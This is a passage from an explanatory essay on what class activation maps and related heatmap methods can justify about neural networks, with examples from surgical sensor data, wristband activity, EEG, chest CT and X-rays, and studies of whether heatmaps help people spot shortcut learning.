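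Thirty-nine recordings are too few to support that claim. The network classified every recording correctly in ten random splits, but each split held out only about eight recordings, and those same eight were used to decide when to stop training. The splits were also made by recording, not by surgeon. JIGSAWS contains repeated attempts by only eight surgeons, so a held-out recording usually came from someone whose other attempts were in the training data. The network may have learned how particular surgeons grip, which would produce the same accuracy and the same activation maps. Testing on unseen surgeons would settle this, but it would require recordings from many more surgeons.

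The next check is to mask the left gripper angle during the gesture and see whether the novice score falls more than when other sensors are masked. Masking the handle's sensor alone might not change the score, because the instrument follows the handle and the instrument's own gripper angle carries nearly the same information. The check would therefore also have to mask sensors in pairs, and 76 sensors form 2,850 pairs.

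The gripper angle may also have come first by chance, since one of the 836 combinations of 76 sensors and 11 gestures had to. The result would be more convincing if the gripper angle also came first for networks trained on different surgeons, but not for networks trained on shuffled labels. dCAM's record with this many series is mixed. On artificial data with 60 or 100 series, dCNN's maps scored only 0.20 to 0.44 for locating the patterns, even where a single pattern was enough to identify the class. Those scores are far above chance, but many of the features the maps highlighted most strongly were outside the patterns.

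Even a confirmed result would describe only the network, not the surgeons. One can learn whether novices grip differently by comparing the recorded angles. Neither analysis would show whether a different grip would make them better surgeons, since the classes reflect hours of practice rather than the quality of the stitches.

### Hours and activities, electrodes and rhythms

Wearable sensors raise the same problem on a longer time scale. In *HealthCAT*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict from a week of wristband data whether each of 206 adolescents had a healthy weight. Each hour had six numbers: the time spent in moderate-to-vigorous activity, light activity and sitting, and the number of bouts of each. They then gave each hour one score, using a relative of the class activation map that multiplies the network's internal representation of the hour by its gradient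 and by attention weights.

They tested these scores by masking, keeping only the highest-scoring quarter of the hours and setting the rest to zero. The network then reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.758, compared with 0.635 for randomly chosen hours. For minute-by-minute recordings of 100 sleepers, the figures were 0.725 and 0.659.

This is decent evidence that the scores find informative times, although keeping half of the hours oddly gave a lower F1 score (0.718) than keeping a quarter. Yu and colleagues think that the stricter mask filters out noise. Alternatively, the gaps themselves may reveal the class, since the method chose the hours using class-specific scores. Holes in photographs can reveal the class in this way.

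Yu and colleagues also plot each hour's score against the minutes of each activity. An hour with 45 minutes of vigorous activity, 10 of light activity and 5 of sitting, and a score of 0.8, would appear at 0.8 in all three charts. For one participant, a high score at nine in the morning coincided with 40 to 50 minutes of vigorous activity, and Yu and colleagues read this as evidence that the activity supported the prediction of good fitness. The score justifies saying that the hour from nine to ten supported the prediction, but not that the vigorous activity in that hour did.

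They also noticed that neighbouring periods of sitting sometimes had opposite scores, and they suggest that the effect of sitting depends on its context. That may be true, but we would also expect opposite scores if the scores had little to do with sitting. Masking one activity at a time would help to tell these explanations apart, although less sitting in an hour always means more of some other activity.

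In *MSCGC-KAN*, Gong, She and colleagues (2026) built a network that recognises emotions from EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The network learns a matrix of weights between electrodes. Row 5 of the matrix always belongs to electrode 5, but by the time the network applies the matrix, an attention mechanism has mixed information from other electrodes into every row. A row's label can therefore suggest a closer link to one electrode than the row still has, and Gong and colleagues warn against treating the weights as connections between raw signals or between parts of the brain. A large weight justifies saying that the network passes information between the rows labelled with those two electrodes. Saying that the emotion depends on a connection between the brain regions under them would need quite different evidence.

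Testing a claim about a single electrode requires changing the input. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) mask electrodes and time segments to measure how far the network's confidence falls, and alter frequency bands to measure how much each brain rhythm contributes. They summarise the results separately by electrode, time and frequency. If masking an electrode lowers the confidence, it is reasonable to conclude that the network used that electrode, although the confidence may also have fallen because the masked input is unlike the training data. If the confidence stays the same, a neighbouring electrode with a similar signal may have supplied the same information.

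The separate summaries can still mislead when combined. With 20 electrodes, 10 time segments and 5 frequency bands, there are 35 summary values but 1,000 combinations. Ma and Wang pass their results to a large language model, which writes a report for clinicians. As an example of a useful conclusion, they mention inferring high attention from weak alpha waves at the back of the head. High values for the alpha band and for the rear electrodes would not establish that the network used alpha waves at the back, because it might use alpha waves at the front and another rhythm at the back. Testing this would require altering the alpha band in the rear electrodes only.

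### Lungs, heart and body wall

A CT scan has just one number at each point, its density, so a user has no sensors or colours to confuse but can still be misled about location. Draelos and Carin drew heatmaps for two lung findings using a network trained on RAD-ChestCT, a collection of 36,316 chest scans labelled with 83 kinds of abnormality. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted the heart and the body wall, while the HiResCAM maps for the same network and scans highlighted the lungs.

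Someone who had seen only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected or retrained a network that was using a sensible part of the scan. It would be more dangerous if Grad-CAM's averaging highlighted the lungs when the network relied on something outside them, which is also possible. Draelos and Carin chose these scans as illustrations and don't report how often the two methods disagree about the organ, so the size of the risk is unknown.

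If the network has a single fully connected layer after its last feature maps, HiResCAM's proof applies and the HiResCAM map justifies saying "Last-layer positions over the lungs raised the score for this finding." It doesn't justify saying "The network ignored the heart", because the receptive fields of those positions may include the heart. A Grad-CAM map alone doesn't even justify a claim about the last layer. To find out whether the heart mattered, one could replace it with heart tissue from a healthy scan and run the network again.

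### Agreement with radiologists

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) compared heatmaps with radiologists' markings on a much larger scale. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One was a DenseNet-121, which ends in global average pooling, so its Grad-CAM maps are class activation maps without the negative values. The other was a vision transformer.

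For 520 findings at Stanford, one group of radiologists outlined the abnormality and another marked the single point that best represented it. The radiologists' point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The heatmap's hottest point fell inside it 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. Results varied greatly by finding. DenseNet's hottest point was in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi.

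These figures measure agreement with radiologists, and a disagreement has several possible causes. DenseNet may have used something other than the abnormality, in which case a faithful map should miss the radiologists' outline. Or it may have used the abnormality through activations centred elsewhere. This matters most for thin or small findings, because the map has only 10 × 10 positions. Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't cause the disagreement in this network.

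Chapagai and colleagues then asked whether a heatmap can warn a doctor that a prediction is wrong. For each prediction, they divided the share of heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest fills half of the image and has 80% of the heat, the result is 1.6. For DenseNet, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false alarms.

The table shows how often a correct alarm scored higher than a false one when one picks a pair at random, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

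| Test site | Heat inside the chest | DenseNet's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heat was informative only in Hanoi, and it was less informative there than the network's confidence. At the training hospital, false alarms had slightly more concentrated heat than correct ones at the same confidence, so a detector that combined heat and confidence learned to treat concentrated heat as a sign of a false alarm. In Hanoi the pattern was reversed, and the combined detector did worse than confidence alone.

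This is partly because DenseNet's map only divides the class score among positions, so a confident false alarm must have strong evidence somewhere on the map, usually in the chest. The map also shows where the evidence is, but in this study the location was a poor indicator of whether the network was right.

The measure is crude, however, because heat on the wrong lung counts as fully plausible. A radiologist looking at the map might notice problems that the measure doesn't capture, but Chapagai and colleagues didn't test this with radiologists. The labels at the training hospital came from written reports and contain errors, so some of the "false" alarms there were probably real findings.

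Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine classes, and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or the chest. The network had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review can't show whether maps for wrong predictions look different. In Chapagai and colleagues' data, maps for wrong predictions usually looked no different from maps for correct ones, which casts doubt on the common practice of treating heat on the lungs as a sign that the prediction is right. A DenseNet map with heat on the lower left lung justifies saying "Most of the evidence for pneumonia came from last-layer positions over the lower left lung", but not "The heat is on the lung, so the patient probably has pneumonia".

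### Colour, shape or texture

Suppose a class activation map for a photograph of a woodpecker is hottest on the head. The network may have responded to the red crown, the outline of the beak, the stripes on the face, or the red and the stripes together. The map would look the same in each case because these features occupy the same few positions. It supports the claim that positions over the head raised the score for this species, but it doesn't show whether the network recognised the red crown.

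Giving the map a row for each of the three colour layers would not help much, because shape and texture are relations between many pixels, which no single pixel or colour value contains. One can test colour and texture by editing the photograph. Turning the head grey removes its colour, and blurring it inside its outline removes its texture. If each edit alone lowers the score by 3 and both together also lower it by 3, the network needed colour and texture in combination, as with two sensors that are both necessary.

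Concept-based explanations try to identify directly what the network found at a position. The simplest starting point is the map, because each of its values is an exact sum of contributions from the last layer's filters. If people knew what each filter responds to, they could say what the network had found at that position.

Concept relevance propagation, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the class score back through one chosen filter at a time, which produces a separate heatmap for each filter. It also collects the images in which each filter contributed most, so that people can name the filter. The name is still an interpretation. If all the collected images show red, striped heads, people can't tell from them whether the filter depends on the red, the stripes or both.

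In TCAV, another concept-based method, the user chooses a concept, such as stripes, and supplies images with and without it. A linear classifier learns the direction in which the activations of the two sets differ. TCAV then calculates the percentage of images of a class for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score.

This shows what the class score is sensitive to, but not where the concept appears in a particular image. In a network with global average pooling, it also has to use a layer before the last one, because the score is a linear function of the last layer's activations. A step in a given direction in the last layer changes the score by the same amount for every image, so the result can only be 0% or 100%.

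### Whether heatmaps help people find shortcuts

People often use heatmaps to check whether a network relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this check on networks they had trained to use a shortcut. They added a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They counted a network as relying on the added signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class.

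They then showed the predictions of a dog-breed classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and asked how likely these participants would be to recommend it for use. Some saw only the predictions. Others also saw pixel-level gradient maps, TCAV results, or the training images that had influenced the prediction most. None of the explanations helped participants detect a shortcut when nobody had told them about possible shortcuts. When they knew what to look for, only TCAV helped, and only for the visible signals.

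The experiment didn't include class activation maps, whose smooth highlighting might make a tag easier to see than scattered pixels would. Two of its lessons probably still apply to them. First, no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the images someone inspects, however faithful the method. Second, background blur covers the same area as the objects in the background, so a viewer who saw a map correctly highlight that area would more likely suspect the grass or the furniture than the blur.

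In tests without participants, gradient maps also gave false alarms, sometimes highlighting the added signal even for networks that did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using heatmaps to confirm a specific suspicion, with images that contain the suspected signal and maps for the class it is supposed to indicate. If such a map highlights a hospital tag, we can say that the tag may be a shortcut and that we should remove it and run the network again. Maps that highlight nothing unusual don't justify concluding that a network has no shortcuts.

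*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism, stating in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal such shortcuts. This doesn't contradict the result with participants, because people can miss the trace of a shortcut in an explanation.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) studied how much heatmaps helped 1,150 participants understand an AI system in three realistic situations. The benefit of each heatmap method varied widely between situations. A heatmap that has helped people with one task may therefore be of little use for another, and the only way to know is to test it with the people who will use it. Colin and colleagues recommend developing explanations that provide a different kind of information,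 rather than only refining heatmaps.
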